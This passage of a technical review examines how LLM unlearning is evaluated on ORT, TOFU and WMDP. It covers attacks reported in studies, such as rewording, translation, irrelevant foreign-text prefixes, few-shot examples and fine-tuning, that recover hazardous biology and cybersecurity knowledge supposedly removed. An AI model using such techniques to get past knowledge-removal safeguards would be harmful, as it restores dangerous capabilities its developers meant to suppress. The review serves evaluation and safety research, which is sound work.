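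The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the correct letter by only 20%, which could mean that the model kept the knowledge and the training didn't target the letter. But recognising an answer also takes less knowledge than producing it, so a model that had lost part of what it knew about King might be unable to name *Carrie* as his first published novel and still pick it from a list. Letter-by-letter questions give no options to recognise, so they are a better test of whether a method has suppressed only particular tokens.

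### How much of the drop is general damage

ORT's retain-set questions show that NPO removed most of Mistral's ability to spell out answers about anyone. The probability of letter-by-letter answers about the forgotten people fell by 80%, from 27.4% to 5.6%, apparently the strongest forgetting in the study, but it also fell by 72% on the retain set, from 26.8% to 7.6%. Gradient ascent and DPO had similar effects, with drops of 55% and 51% on the forget set and of 42% and 45% on the retain set.

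A rough way to separate forgetting from damage is to divide the share of probability that remains on the forget set by the share that remains on the retain set:

$$\text{extra drop} = 1 - \frac{p'_{f}/p_{f}}{p'_{r}/p_{r}}$$

Here $p$ is the average probability of the correct answer before unlearning, $p'$ is that probability afterwards, and $f$ and $r$ stand for the forget and retain sets. For NPO on Mistral's letter-by-letter questions, the shares are 0.205 and 0.284, so the extra drop is 28%. The next table gives the extra drop calculated from the figures that Ye and colleagues report. A negative number means that the probability fell by a larger proportion on the retain set than on the forget set.

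| Extra drop on the forget set | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, gradient ascent | 37% | 35% | 13% | 11% |
| Llama3, NPO | 43% | 41% | 14% | 13% |
| Llama3, refusal tuning | 19% | 7% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama3, DPO | 24% | 9% | 3% | 6% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 31% | 30% | 2% | 23% |
| Mistral, NPO | 35% | 34% | 3% | 28% |
| Mistral, refusal tuning | 23% | −17% | −1% | 4% |
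| Mistral, DPO | 24% | 13% | 0% | 11% |

For the two methods that trained on prose, the extra drop on Llama3 is nearly the same in the two question forms that call for the original tokens and about a third as large in the two that don't. On Mistral, multiple choice fits this pattern, but the extra drop for letter-by-letter answers isn't far below the one for open questions. Mistral's letter-by-letter results give little support to the idea that forgetting stops at the trained tokens, but they don't refute it either, because Mistral has nearly lost the ability to spell out answers and is therefore a poor subject for the test.

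Refusal tuning does much worse after this correction. Its 58% drop on Llama3's open questions shrinks to 19%, because the probability of correct answers to retain-set questions also fell, by 48%. Ye and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes refused questions unrelated to the person it was supposed to forget. On Mistral, refusal tuning damaged fill-in-the-blank answers on the retain set more than those on the forget set, so the apparent forgetting in that form may be entirely due to general damage.

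The division assumes that damage scales the probabilities in both sets by the same factor. But the retain questions are about other facts and often start from a different probability (58.9% against 46.1% for Llama3's open questions), so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

### Formats with different floors

A stronger objection to the ORT results is that relative drops aren't comparable across formats. If Llama3 forgot the facts completely, its probability on four-option multiple-choice questions would fall from 71.5% to the chance level of 25%, a relative drop of 65%, while the probability of an open answer could fall by nearly 100%.

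Subtracting chance, as with accuracy on WMDP, raises the multiple-choice drop for gradient ascent on Llama3 from 20% to 31%. That is much closer to the 49% drop for fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts, though still smaller. The gap also depends on the number of answer options. With only two, the corrected drop would be 67%, and multiple choice would show more forgetting than fill-in-the-blank.

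Even this correction is approximate, because the other formats have floors too. A model with no information about King could complete "Stephen King is an American ___" with "author" now and then, since many famous Americans are authors. In multiple choice, the probability of the right letter can fall below 25%, because NPO can make all four letters improbable, as Fan and colleagues found on WMDP. ORT has no retrained reference model to show the true floor in each format, since the models learned about these people in pretraining.

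The objection doesn't explain the difference between open and letter-by-letter questions on Llama3. Both require the model to produce the same answer without any options, so a model that lacks the fact should score about equally low on both. The probabilities before unlearning are also similar, at 46.1% and 42.5%. The original model may be slightly worse at spelling answers out than at stating them, but if this lowers every probability by the same factor, it won't affect the relative drop. Gradient ascent and NPO still lowered the probability of ordinary answers by more than twice as much as that of spelled-out ones.

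Floors also can't explain why refusal tuning fails to carry over to other formats, because gradient ascent faces the same floor on the same questions, and which method works better depends on the format. On Llama3's open questions, refusal tuning lowered the probability of the answers more than gradient ascent did (58% against 42%). It lowered the probability less on fill-in-the-blank sentences (34% against 49%) and much less on multiple choice (6% against 20%). Gradient ascent's larger reductions in the last two formats also show that the probabilities could have fallen further than they did under refusal tuning.

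On Mistral, multiple-choice accuracy drops by only 3% for gradient ascent and 4% for NPO, and no plausible floor from guessing explains drops this small. If the questions had two options, correcting for guessing would raise the drops to 11% and 13%, compared with 41% and 55% for fill-in-the-blank. But ORT scores only the letter, and Feng and colleagues found that scoring the letter and scoring the full answer can lead to opposite conclusions. The drops on Mistral might be larger if ORT scored the full answers.

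Ye and colleagues conclude that form-dependent bias is widespread and severe. For methods trained on questions, the evidence is strong on both models, at least for multiple choice. For methods trained on prose, it is strong on Llama3 but mixed on Mistral. As a remedy, they propose ROCR, which edits the model's internal representation of the person's name.

### An earlier test with invented authors

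Before ORT, Joshi, Saha and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning depends on format. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations*, they rewrote the questions about TOFU's invented authors in five new formats. An advantage over ORT is that these authors are invented, so the pretrained model's score provides a floor for each format.

Two of the formats are multiple choice (with two, three or four options) and fill-in-the-blank. The blank always comes near the end of the sentence because the model predicts text from left to right. A third format is an analogy, in which the prompt names one author and their birthplace, then a second author whose birthplace the model must supply. The first author always comes from the retain set, so the model can tell from the prompt which kind of fact to retrieve without being given any information about the forgotten author.

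In the other two formats, successful unlearning shouldn't lower the score. In the odd-one-out format, the prompt contains several facts, one from the forget set and the rest from the retain set, or the reverse. Before unlearning, the model should have no way to tell them apart, because it learned them all in the same way. After unlearning, its score should rise, because only the retain-set facts are still familiar. In the comprehension format, the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. Forgetting the author shouldn't stop the model from using the passage, so its score should stay the same.

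Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on TOFU's question–answer pairs, then made the models unlearn some of the dataset's authors using the same format. They used gradient ascent and two variants of it. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set, and KL minimization adds a penalty for changes in the model's original predictions on that set.

On ordinary questions about the forgotten authors, the unlearned Llama-2 model scored far below the fine-tuned model but still above the pretrained one, which suggests fairly successful forgetting. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the unlearned model scored much higher than the pretrained model and lost less of what it had gained from fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues report the same pattern for all three methods and both models.

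The measured floor removes one source of doubt, but the study scores each format differently. It scores ordinary questions by ROUGE, multiple choice by the share of correct letters, and fill-in-the-blank by a length-adjusted probability, so a gap of the same size may mean different things in different formats. Dividing the unlearned model's advantage over the pretrained model by the fine-tuned model's could put the results on a common scale. Even then, a change of wording alone could lower the ROUGE score without affecting the probability of the missing word.

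Individual examples also suggest that the format that reveals unlearned knowledge can differ from fact to fact. In one, the unlearned model chose the right option in multiple choice but failed to produce the expected text in another format. In another, it answered an ordinary question almost correctly but gave wrong answers in two other formats. Adding only multiple choice to an evaluation that uses ordinary questions may therefore not be enough.

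The comprehension results suggest damage similar to that seen on ORT's retain set. Unlearning lowered the models' scores on authors they were supposed to remember, even though the passage contained the answers. The methods had evidently made the models worse at finding answers in a passage, so any format that depends on this skill will make forgetting look stronger than it is.

All the learning and unlearning in this study took place in one format. Joshi and colleagues suggest a harder test, in which a model learns the facts as both ordinary and multiple-choice questions but the developer has only the ordinary ones for unlearning. This would be closer to unlearning in pretrained models, whose training data contains most facts about famous people in many forms.

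### Unlearning with one set of questions and testing with another

Another way to test whether unlearning depends on question form is to unlearn the same facts twice, with a different set of questions each time. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* does this for claims from scientific papers. It divides its multiple-choice, true/false and other questions into two sets that cover the same claims. If a method removes a claim, unlearning with one set should also lower the score on the other.

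Unlearning usually didn't carry over to other question forms. In one experiment on computer science claims, training OLMo-3-7B with gradient difference on one set of questions lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 94% to 58% on that set, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set. Training on the second set instead lowered accuracy by 6 points on that set and by 16 points on the first. Accuracy also fell by about 6 points on each of the two retain sets, so the training caused little forgetting specific to the questions it used.

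Forgetting did carry over in some experiments with Llama-3-8B. Unlearning the first set of medical questions using NPO with an added retain term reduced accuracy from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the second. But the model's score on MMLU, which comes from outside the study's data, also fell from 65% to 47%. This suggests that the forgetting spread partly because the whole model got worse. Retain-set scores rose, but that is weak evidence against general damage because the retain term trains the model on similar questions.

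The two sets of questions differ in both wording and form, so these experiments can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of form. They do show that a large drop on the trained questions is weak evidence of a drop on other questions about the same claim.

If forgetting depends on the form of the training text, changing that text to match the test should help, and *DUET* (2026) reports a case where it did. The method trains a model to imitate a teacher model that has a protective instruction in front of its input. The researchers tested it in another format by turning questions about Harry Potter into passages for the model to continue. DUET held up better than the other methods, but a version trained on statements instead of questions did best overall. The test had only 100 passages about Harry Potter and 100 on general knowledge. Developers can also only train on formats they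 think of, and users may choose others.

### Changing only the layout

All of these comparisons change the task. *Unlearners Can Lie* keeps the task the same and changes only how the question is presented, using a standard template and six variations for WMDP's biology questions. Some variations put "ONLY" in capitals in the instructions, use lower-case option letters, or replace the letters with labels such as "alpha" and "beta".

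The paper measures consistency as the standard deviation, across templates, of how often the model picks the fifth option, "I don't know". For the original Zephyr-7B it was 1.1 percentage points. It rose to 12.1 after RMU and to 22.7 when refusal training followed RMU. With ReVa, the paper's own addition to RMU, it was 2.2. The template therefore strongly affected how often some unlearned models picked "I don't know". Some of this effect may come from the one template that encourages the model to pick this option when unsure.

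These figures don't show whether layout brings forgotten knowledge back, since they don't measure how often the model picks the correct option. Results for a second model, which the paper calls Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another, show how little they may have to do with knowledge. A variant of NPO chose the fifth option 57.14% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 49.49 points. With seven templates (the standard one and its six variations), a model that always chose the fifth option in four of them and never in the other three would have an average of 4/7, or 57.14%, and a standard deviation of

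$$\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{7} \times \tfrac{3}{7}} \approx 49.49\%$$

The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. The model chose the fifth option just as often when a remark about the weather in California replaced the text "I don't know", and it scored zero on an instruction-following test. Changing the template seems to have switched the model between two fixed response patterns. The original version of this second model had a standard deviation of 23.7 points, so layout can have a large effect even without unlearning.

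*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives better evidence that layout can reveal surviving knowledge. It tests LLaVA, an open model that takes both images and text, by changing the order of the answer options. The researchers first taught the model each question with its options in several orders, so that it would learn the content of the right answer and not just its position. They then made the model unlearn some of the questions with the options in their original order.

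On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, an unlearned model got some forget-set questions wrong in the original order. It answered 25% of those correctly in every other order tested. The figure was 6% for a retrained reference model, so guessing and general knowledge can't explain most of the 25%. On MMBench, another set of questions about images, the figures were nearly the same, at 9% for the unlearned model and 7% for the reference.

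Layout probably matters less than question form. In ORT, switching between matched question forms cut the measured forgetting by at least half in several cases, and neither general damage to the model nor unequal score floors explains the cleanest of these comparisons. Reordering the options exposed surviving knowledge on one dataset but not on another, and the template experiment didn't measure correct answers. None of these studies varies both layout and question form on the same unlearned model, so the size of the difference is unknown.

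## Hazardous-knowledge tests with reworded and few-shot prompts

A tester can also keep the multiple-choice task and change the wording of the question or the text around it. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) did this with models that had unlearned WMDP's hazardous material and reported that simple changes could raise accuracy more than tenfold. About half of that increase would have appeared if the models had merely started guessing again.

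### How the test worked

Doshi and Stickland used two open models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and two unlearning methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is Yao and colleagues' version of gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing predictions on the retain set.

The tests used 42 variations of the prompt. Seventeen began with five solved multiple-choice questions from a single subject other than biology, such as law or mathematics. The other 25 put irrelevant text before the question, recast it as a conversation or a poem, simplified its vocabulary, replaced technical terms with placeholders, translated it, or combined two of these changes. The model had to write the letter of its answer, and any other output counted as wrong.

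The results depend partly on how the unlearned models were chosen. Training settings were varied until a version scored below 20% on the unlearning test while still scoring above 50% on MMLU and above 5 on MT-Bench. Random guessing would score above 20% on the unlearning test, so this rule favours models that often give no valid answer. The only exception was the RMU version of Zephyr, which Li and colleagues had already published, but it also scored below 20%.

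### What the tenfold increase consists of

Accuracy rose more than tenfold in only two cases, both when translated questions were given to Llama after unlearning with LLMU. It rose from 3.0% to 37.4% in biology and from 1.0% to 17.8% in cybersecurity, where it remained below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. A tenfold rise is possible only from a score of 10% or less, which is already far below chance. Solved examples never raised a score by more than about three and a half times.

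The accuracy of written answers is the product of two quantities:

$$a = v \times a_v$$

The share of questions to which the model gives a valid answer is $v$, and its accuracy on those questions is $a_v$. Doshi and Stickland report overall accuracy $a$ and $a_v$, so $v = a/a_v$. For Llama after LLMU, the share of biology questions with a valid answer rose from 5% to 77%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 59% to 49%. The twelvefold rise in $a$ therefore came entirely from the model answering more often.

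This doesn't mean that the model was only guessing. It gave valid answers to about 980 translated questions, and guessing would get a quarter of them right, not half. One way to separate knowledge from the habit of answering is to credit the model with a guess wherever it gives no valid answer:

$$a_{adj} = a + \frac{1 - v}{4}$$

The table applies this to all eight WMDP results. Arrows lead from the original wording to the variant with the highest accuracy.

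| Model, method and subject | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Valid answers | Correct among valid | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% → 37.4% | 5% → 77% | 59% → 49% | 27% → 43% |
| Llama, LLMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 1.0% → 17.8% | 2% → 38% | 51% → 47% | 26% → 33% |
| Llama, RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Llama, RMU, cybersecurity | 46.6% | 6.0% | 18% | 34% | 27% |
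| Zephyr, LLMU, biology | 66.3% | 18.5% → 22.0% | 27% → 36% | 69% → 61% | 37% → 38% |
| Zephyr, LLMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 14.3% | 22% | 64% | 34% |
| Zephyr, RMU, biology | 66.3% | 14.6% → 27.4% | 37% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 30% → 33% |
| Zephyr, RMU, cybersecurity | 42.0% | 10.6% → 24.1% | 27% → 65% | 40% → 37% | 29% → 33% |

Three rows have no arrow. In cybersecurity, no variant beat the original wording for Zephyr after LLMU. For Llama after RMU, Doshi and Stickland disregarded every variant because fewer than 35% of the model's valid answers were correct, which they considered too close to guessing.

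In the two tenfold cases, adjusted accuracy rose by 16 points in biology and 8 in cybersecurity, about half of the unadjusted gains. With RMU on Zephyr, it rose by 3 or 4 points. Accuracy among valid answers fell whenever a variant raised the overall score. The extra questions the model answered may have been harder, so this fall doesn't show that the variants made the model worse.

Even the adjusted figures may overstate how much hazardous knowledge came back. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model was trained on almost none of the hazardous material and still scored 40% in biology, which is a rough baseline. The 33% for RMU on Zephyr is below it, and the 43% for LLMU on Llama is only slightly above it.

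One weakness of the adjustment is that it assumes the model has no knowledge of the answer when it fails to write a letter. There is evidence that the preferences of models unlearned with RMU are random among the letters in those cases, but nobody has checked this for LLMU. Doshi and Stickland also report only the variant with the highest raw accuracy, which will tend to be the one with the most valid answers. Another variant might have brought out more knowledge with fewer valid answers.

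### Why unlearned models stop giving valid answers

General damage to the models explains some of the invalid answers. After LLMU, Llama's MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score from 8.07 to 5.17. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 7.9 to about 30,000 for Zephyr on ordinary web text. A model this damaged may fail to give an answer letter whether or not it retains the knowledge being tested.

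RMU did much less damage to ordinary text but also made models avoid the four options. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, to WMDP's biology questions. The original model preferred it 12.4% of the time and the RMU model 62.5%. Otherwise, the RMU model spread its choices almost evenly over the four real options. One would expect such a model to have a raw score below 25%, and that score would rise if a prompt merely got the model to choose a letter.

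### Stronger evidence from outside WMDP

Doshi and Stickland also tried to remove a much broader topic, training the same two models to forget Wikipedia's biology articles and then testing them on MMLU's biology subjects. For all four combinations of model and unlearning method, adding solved examples from an unrelated subject to the prompt raised accuracy more than any rewording did.

On Llama, the gain came from both more valid answers and a higher share of correct ones. After LLMU, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 39.6%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 57% to 64%, not far from the original model's 70%. After RMU, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 37.6%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from 34% to 42%. Adjusted for guessing, RMU's score rose from 29% to 40%. RMU's resistance to prompt changes on WMDP therefore may not extend to broader topics, or to models that others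 have trained with different settings.

A further experiment shows why a failed prompt is weak evidence that knowledge is gone. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned the unlearned models for 1,000 steps on general web text. Llama after RMU, from which no prompt had recovered anything useful on WMDP, then scored 72.0% in biology, slightly more than before unlearning. The model is unlikely to have learned so much hazardous biology from so little general text, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and the prompts had failed to elicit it. Doshi and Stickland conclude that both methods teach the model a filter that blocks certain questions.

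### Eight methods on the same questions

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested 15 unlearned models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama-3 families with similar prompt changes. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to reword WMDP's biology questions, and graded each model both by the answer letter it wrote and by letter scoring.

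The study covered eight methods but applied all of them only to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Besides RMU, ELM and gradient difference, these included representation rerouting, the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) and representation noising aim to make a model resist later fine-tuning. RMU with latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden states during unlearning. The eighth method was PullBack & proJect (PB&J).

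The next table gives letter-scored accuracy on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the original questions and for whichever of ten rewordings scored highest. The last column is accuracy on tinyMMLU, a 100-question version of MMLU.

| Method | Original wording | Highest of ten rewordings | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.3% | 29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 31.7% | 50.1% |
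| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 28.8% | 45.6% |
| Representation noising | 25.3% | 26.8% | 37.2% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 35.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 32.7% | 58.5% |
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |

Scores for seven of the eight methods changed by less than 4 points. Changes this small mean little, because picking the highest of ten scores adds a point or two by chance. Jang and colleagues also report two sets of letter scores for ELM on Zephyr that differ by almost 5 points on one rewording.

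Some of the robust models had lost other abilities. Jang and colleagues found that the TAR, gradient difference, representation noising and RMU with latent adversarial training models scored lower on tinyMMLU than the original models. If a model has become worse at multiple choice in general, its score will also stay steady when questions are reworded, so a steady score doesn't show that unlearning removed the right knowledge. The results for RMU, PB&J and representation rerouting are more convincing because those models kept more of their general ability. However, tinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 points.

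### Where ELM failed

ELM's weakness appeared in all three model families. The worst case was Llama3-8B without instruction training, where accuracy on the biology questions rose from 34% to 59% when irrelevant foreign-language text came first. The same kind of text raised accuracy from 30% to 55% on Zephyr and from 29% to 47% on Mistral.

Most other changes had far smaller effects. On Llama3-8B, turning the question into a conversation gave 44% and irrelevant English text gave 41%. Simpler vocabulary gave 30%. Translations into three languages gave between 29% and 30%, so an evaluation that used only translations would have missed the problem.

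These gains can't come from the model starting to give valid answers again, because letter scoring always yields an answer. They are also too large to be luck, and the resulting scores are well above the 40% of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model. Zephyr scored 66.5% before unlearning. With chance subtracted, it appeared to keep about 12% of its knowledge after ELM under the original wording and about 73% when the irrelevant text came first.

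The added text probably didn't supply the answers, because it was generic filler unrelated to biology, unlike the optimised strings that Feng and colleagues examined. The result is therefore some of the clearest evidence that an unlearned model can keep knowledge that the standard WMDP prompt doesn't reveal.

### Written answers and letter probabilities

A model might assign the highest probability to the right letter but fail to write it, perhaps because it has learned to refuse. Jang and colleagues checked for this by comparing written answers with letter probabilities and found that the two agreed closely. For ELM on Zephyr with irrelevant foreign text, accuracy was 57.3% by written answer and 57.1% by letter probability.

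For RMU, the two scoring methods agree only after an adjustment for invalid answers. Zephyr after RMU scored 14.3% by written answer and 30.2% by letter probability, but only 37% of its written answers were valid. When Jang and colleagues gave the model credit for a guess on the invalid ones, its written score rose to 30.1%.

Some of this agreement is automatic, because when the most probable next token is a valid letter, that letter is also the most probable of the four. The informative cases are the 63% of questions for which the most probable token was something else. If the model had retained the answers to these questions, the correct letter would have been the most probable of the four more often than the 25% expected by chance. This happened 25.2% of the time, and the figure stayed between 24% and 27% across the rewordings.

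RMU's low written score therefore doesn't hide correct letter choices. The model may still have knowledge that doesn't affect which letter it chooses. Testing for that requires other measurements, such as Feng and colleagues' scoring of full answers.

The ELM results for the original questions on Zephyr appear to contain an error. The study gives a written accuracy of 18.3%, but it also reports valid answers on 94% of questions and 30.5% correct among those, which implies an accuracy of 28.6%. Several numbers in the row are identical to those for the Vietnamese translation, so someone probably copied them by mistake. The error doesn't affect the main result. A separate run gave a letter-scored accuracy of 30.2% on the original questions, close to the 29.7% that Gandikota and colleagues reported for ELM.

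### Why the two studies seem to disagree about RMU

Doshi and Stickland treat RMU as a filter that simple prompts can get around, while Jang and colleagues describe it as robust. The disagreement is surprising because both groups tested Li and colleagues' published Zephyr model on the same biology questions and got almost identical results with the original wording.

| Zephyr after RMU, biology | Doshi and Stickland | Jang and colleagues |
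|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before unlearning | 66.3% | 66.5% |
| Written accuracy after unlearning | 14.6% | 14.3% |
| Valid answers | 37% | 37% |
| Correct among valid answers | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Written accuracy with credit for guessing | 30.3% | 30.1% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Doshi and Stickland count invalid answers as wrong, so their score starts at 14.6% and nearly doubles to 27.4% when the prompt includes five solved law questions. If invalid answers get credit for guessing, the score rises from 30% to 33%. Jang and colleagues' letter scores ranged from 26% to 34% across 18 rewordings of the questions, so a three-point increase would not have stood out in their data.

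Doshi and Stickland also took their solved examples from unrelated school and university subjects, whereas Jang and colleagues used other WMDP biology questions and found that these examples recovered little. RMU disrupts the model's hidden states on hazardous text, so examples about hazardous biology might trigger the disruption before the model reaches the question. Examples about an unrelated subject such as law would show the model how to answer without triggering it. This would explain why the results differed, but neither study tested this explanation, and the change in scoring could account for most of the difference.

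Solved examples may also teach the model something about the test. When O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved biology questions in the prompt, models trained on filtered data scored higher than circuit-broken ones, even though the filtered data contained hardly any of the hazardous material. A high few-shot score therefore doesn't by itself show that hazardous knowledge has survived.

The studies agree on Llama, since neither recovered a meaningful amount of WMDP knowledge after RMU. The tenfold increases came from LLMU, which Jang and colleagues didn't test. With the most similar method they did test, gradient difference, accuracy stayed near chance, but the method also left the model with a low tinyMMLU score.

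The two studies still differ in what they mean by removal. RMU held up well against the prompts that both tried on WMDP, so it is fair to call these models robust to prompting. But it would go too far to say that the knowledge is gone from their weights, because Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning on unrelated text.

### Why irrelevant text might matter more than translation

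Irrelevant text leaves the question in English, which these models handle best. Translation makes the question harder to understand, so even a model that had forgotten nothing might do worse. Jang and colleagues don't report how the original models scored on the translated questions, so we can't tell how much of a low score is due to forgetting. But models like Zephyr probably read German and French well enough to answer many of the questions, and ELM still scored only about 30% in those languages, so its forgetting does seem to carry over to some translations.

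A foreign language alone is not enough to bring the knowledge back. When Jang and colleagues translated the questions themselves into the language of the most effective irrelevant text, Zephyr with ELM scored 29%. But the model may have understood that language too poorly to show an effect.

The researchers used linear probes to test where in the network the irrelevant text has its effect. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information, here the correct answer, from a model's hidden states. Probes on the ELM model recovered little with the original wording but found the correct answer when the irrelevant text was placed in front. ELM thus does more than block the final output, because otherwise the probes would have found the answer under both wordings. It seems to stop the model from retrieving the knowledge, and the added text seems to restore retrieval.

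The reason for this is not yet known. Jang and colleagues suggest that the way the model splits the foreign text into tokens might disturb the suppression, but they leave this for future work. Length could also be the reason, because ELM trains on passages of up to 700 characters, and the added text pushes the question further into the prompt than it would be in most of those passages. The foreign text was longer than the English text and probably took up many more tokens per word, so the study can't separate the effect of language from that of length. A test using irrelevant passages in several languages, all with the same number of tokens, would separate the two effects.

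There is less support for Doshi and Stickland's suspicion that technical vocabulary triggers the suppression, so simpler words should get past it. Simplifying the questions was the most effective change only for LLMU on Zephyr, where it raised biology accuracy from 18.5% to 22.0%. In Jang and colleagues' letter scores, it never raised ELM's accuracy by more than a point.

Irrelevant text isn't the most effective change for every method either; for LLMU on Llama, translation was. It is safest to test each new method with several kinds of change, but some recent evaluations are narrower. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* reports that its method lost little of its effect when WMDP's biology questions were in Spanish or Russian. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) found that forgetting persisted in Chinese, Spanish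 and Russian and under three jailbreak-style framings. ELM would probably have passed the translation tests too.

### How far the results reach

Every WMDP test in the two main studies was multiple choice, and many of the rewordings changed only the question, which left in place the clues in the options that can give away the answer. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), Gemma-2B, a small open model, answered 172 of WMDP's biology questions correctly in all 24 orders of the options. For 39 of these, it chose the right option in every order even without seeing the question, so rewording the question could not show whether unlearning had worked on them.

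Such shortcuts may also exaggerate how much knowledge returns. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 cybersecurity questions put to an unlearned Llama model. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which an attack raised accuracy, but in only 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance.

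Some of the knowledge that WMDP tests may never have been in the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) searched the WMDP forget texts for long words from each correct answer. It found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. When a model answers a reworded question correctly, the unlearning method may have failed to suppress a fact in the forget texts, or the fact may not have been in them, especially if the question is about cybersecurity.

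Both studies used only models from 2023 or 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models handle more languages and follow unusual prompts better, so translation could well be more effective on them, but neither study tested this.

WMDP's questions and answers are also public, so developers can tune their methods to them. Doshi and Stickland used WMDP scores to decide which unlearned models to test. Both studies needed the answer key to find the most effective variant. An attacker has no key to the questions they care about, but they could use WMDP's published answers to find a wording that works on a particular model, then try it on those questions.

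## Few-shot prompt types and training against the worst one

An attacker can try many prompts and keep the one that works, and a developer can do the same during training. In *MPSelectTune*, Nag, Das and colleagues (2026) measure which kind of few-shot prompt best brings out an unwanted concept, then fine-tune the model against it. In most of their experiments, the concept is a person's gender, which the model can often infer from the pronouns in a short biography.

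### Linear concept erasure

The idea of training against the strongest predictor comes from earlier work on erasing concepts from vectors. BERT, an older language model, can turn a biography into a single vector, from which a simple classifier predicts the person's profession. The vector also encodes the person's gender, and the classifier may rely on it, for instance by predicting that a woman who works in a hospital is a nurse. Linear concept erasure edits the vector so that no linear classifier can predict gender from it.

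Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat this as a game between two players:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P}\; \sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\, g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\right)$$

One player adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a classifier that predicts the concept $y_n$ from the vector $x_n$. The classifier's error is $\ell$, and $g^{-1}$ turns its raw score into a prediction. The other player chooses a projection $P$ that deletes a few directions from every vector. RLACE alternates between the two, so the classifier keeps adapting as the projection changes. Deleting a single direction from the biography vectors lowered gender accuracy from 99.3% to 52.5%, about what a classifier gets by always predicting the more common gender (53.5%). Profession accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

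*LEACE* (2023) replaces the game with a formula. It proves that linear classifiers do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. Half of the proof is easy to follow. A linear classifier's expected loss is at least as high as the loss it would have on the class averages alone, provided the loss is convex. If the averages are identical, the classifier has nothing to tell the classes apart. The smallest edit that makes them identical is

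$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}} W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

$W$ rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}$ picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts this part from the original vector.

Neither method protects against nonlinear classifiers. After RLACE removed gender from a set of word vectors, nonlinear classifiers still recovered it with more than 90% accuracy. For this reason, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) includes nonlinear attackers in its tests of LEACE.

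Ravfogel and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT itself so that a classifier trained alongside it could not predict gender. By the end of training, that classifier did little better than chance. But new classifiers trained on the finished model recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy, so the fine-tuning had worked against the original classifier without removing the information.

### Why prompts complicate erasure

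BERT produces one vector for each biography, and a developer can make sure that the profession classifier receives only the edited version. A prompted language model has no single vector for each biography. It computes its answer from hidden states that depend on the whole prompt, including any solved examples, so the same biography leads to different vectors in different prompts.

An edit that equalises the class averages for one kind of prompt may not do so for another, and pooling the prompts doesn't solve this. Suppose that along some direction the average is +1 for women and −1 for men after two solved examples, but the signs are reversed after five. The averages are equal in the pooled data, which therefore satisfies LEACE's condition, yet anyone who knows which kind of prompt the model received can still infer the gender.

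LEACE can be extended to whole language models through a procedure called concept scrubbing, which edits each layer in turn because a change in one layer alters what reaches the next. Using it to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, raised LLaMA-7B's prediction error on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Deleting random directions had no effect on the error. The researchers left narrower concepts for future work and didn't test whether changing the prompt would bring the concept back.

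Nag and colleagues therefore work with prompts instead of hidden states. MPSelectTune replaces RLACE's opponent, the best linear classifier, with the best of twelve ways of building a few-shot prompt.

### How MPSelectTune works

Every prompt asks for two answers. For biographies, the prompt gives an instruction listing the possible professions and genders, then solved examples, then a new biography. The model has to reply with a profession and a gender, such as "dentist, Female". Predicting the profession is the main task, which the model should keep doing well, and gender is the concept it should forget. For hazardous biology, the prompt pairs a general science question with one from WMDP, and the model answers with two letters.

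The solved examples also contain both answers, with the correct gender. Nag and colleagues use two, three, four or five examples and choose them by one of three rules:

- all at random
- about half by similarity to the new biography, the rest at random
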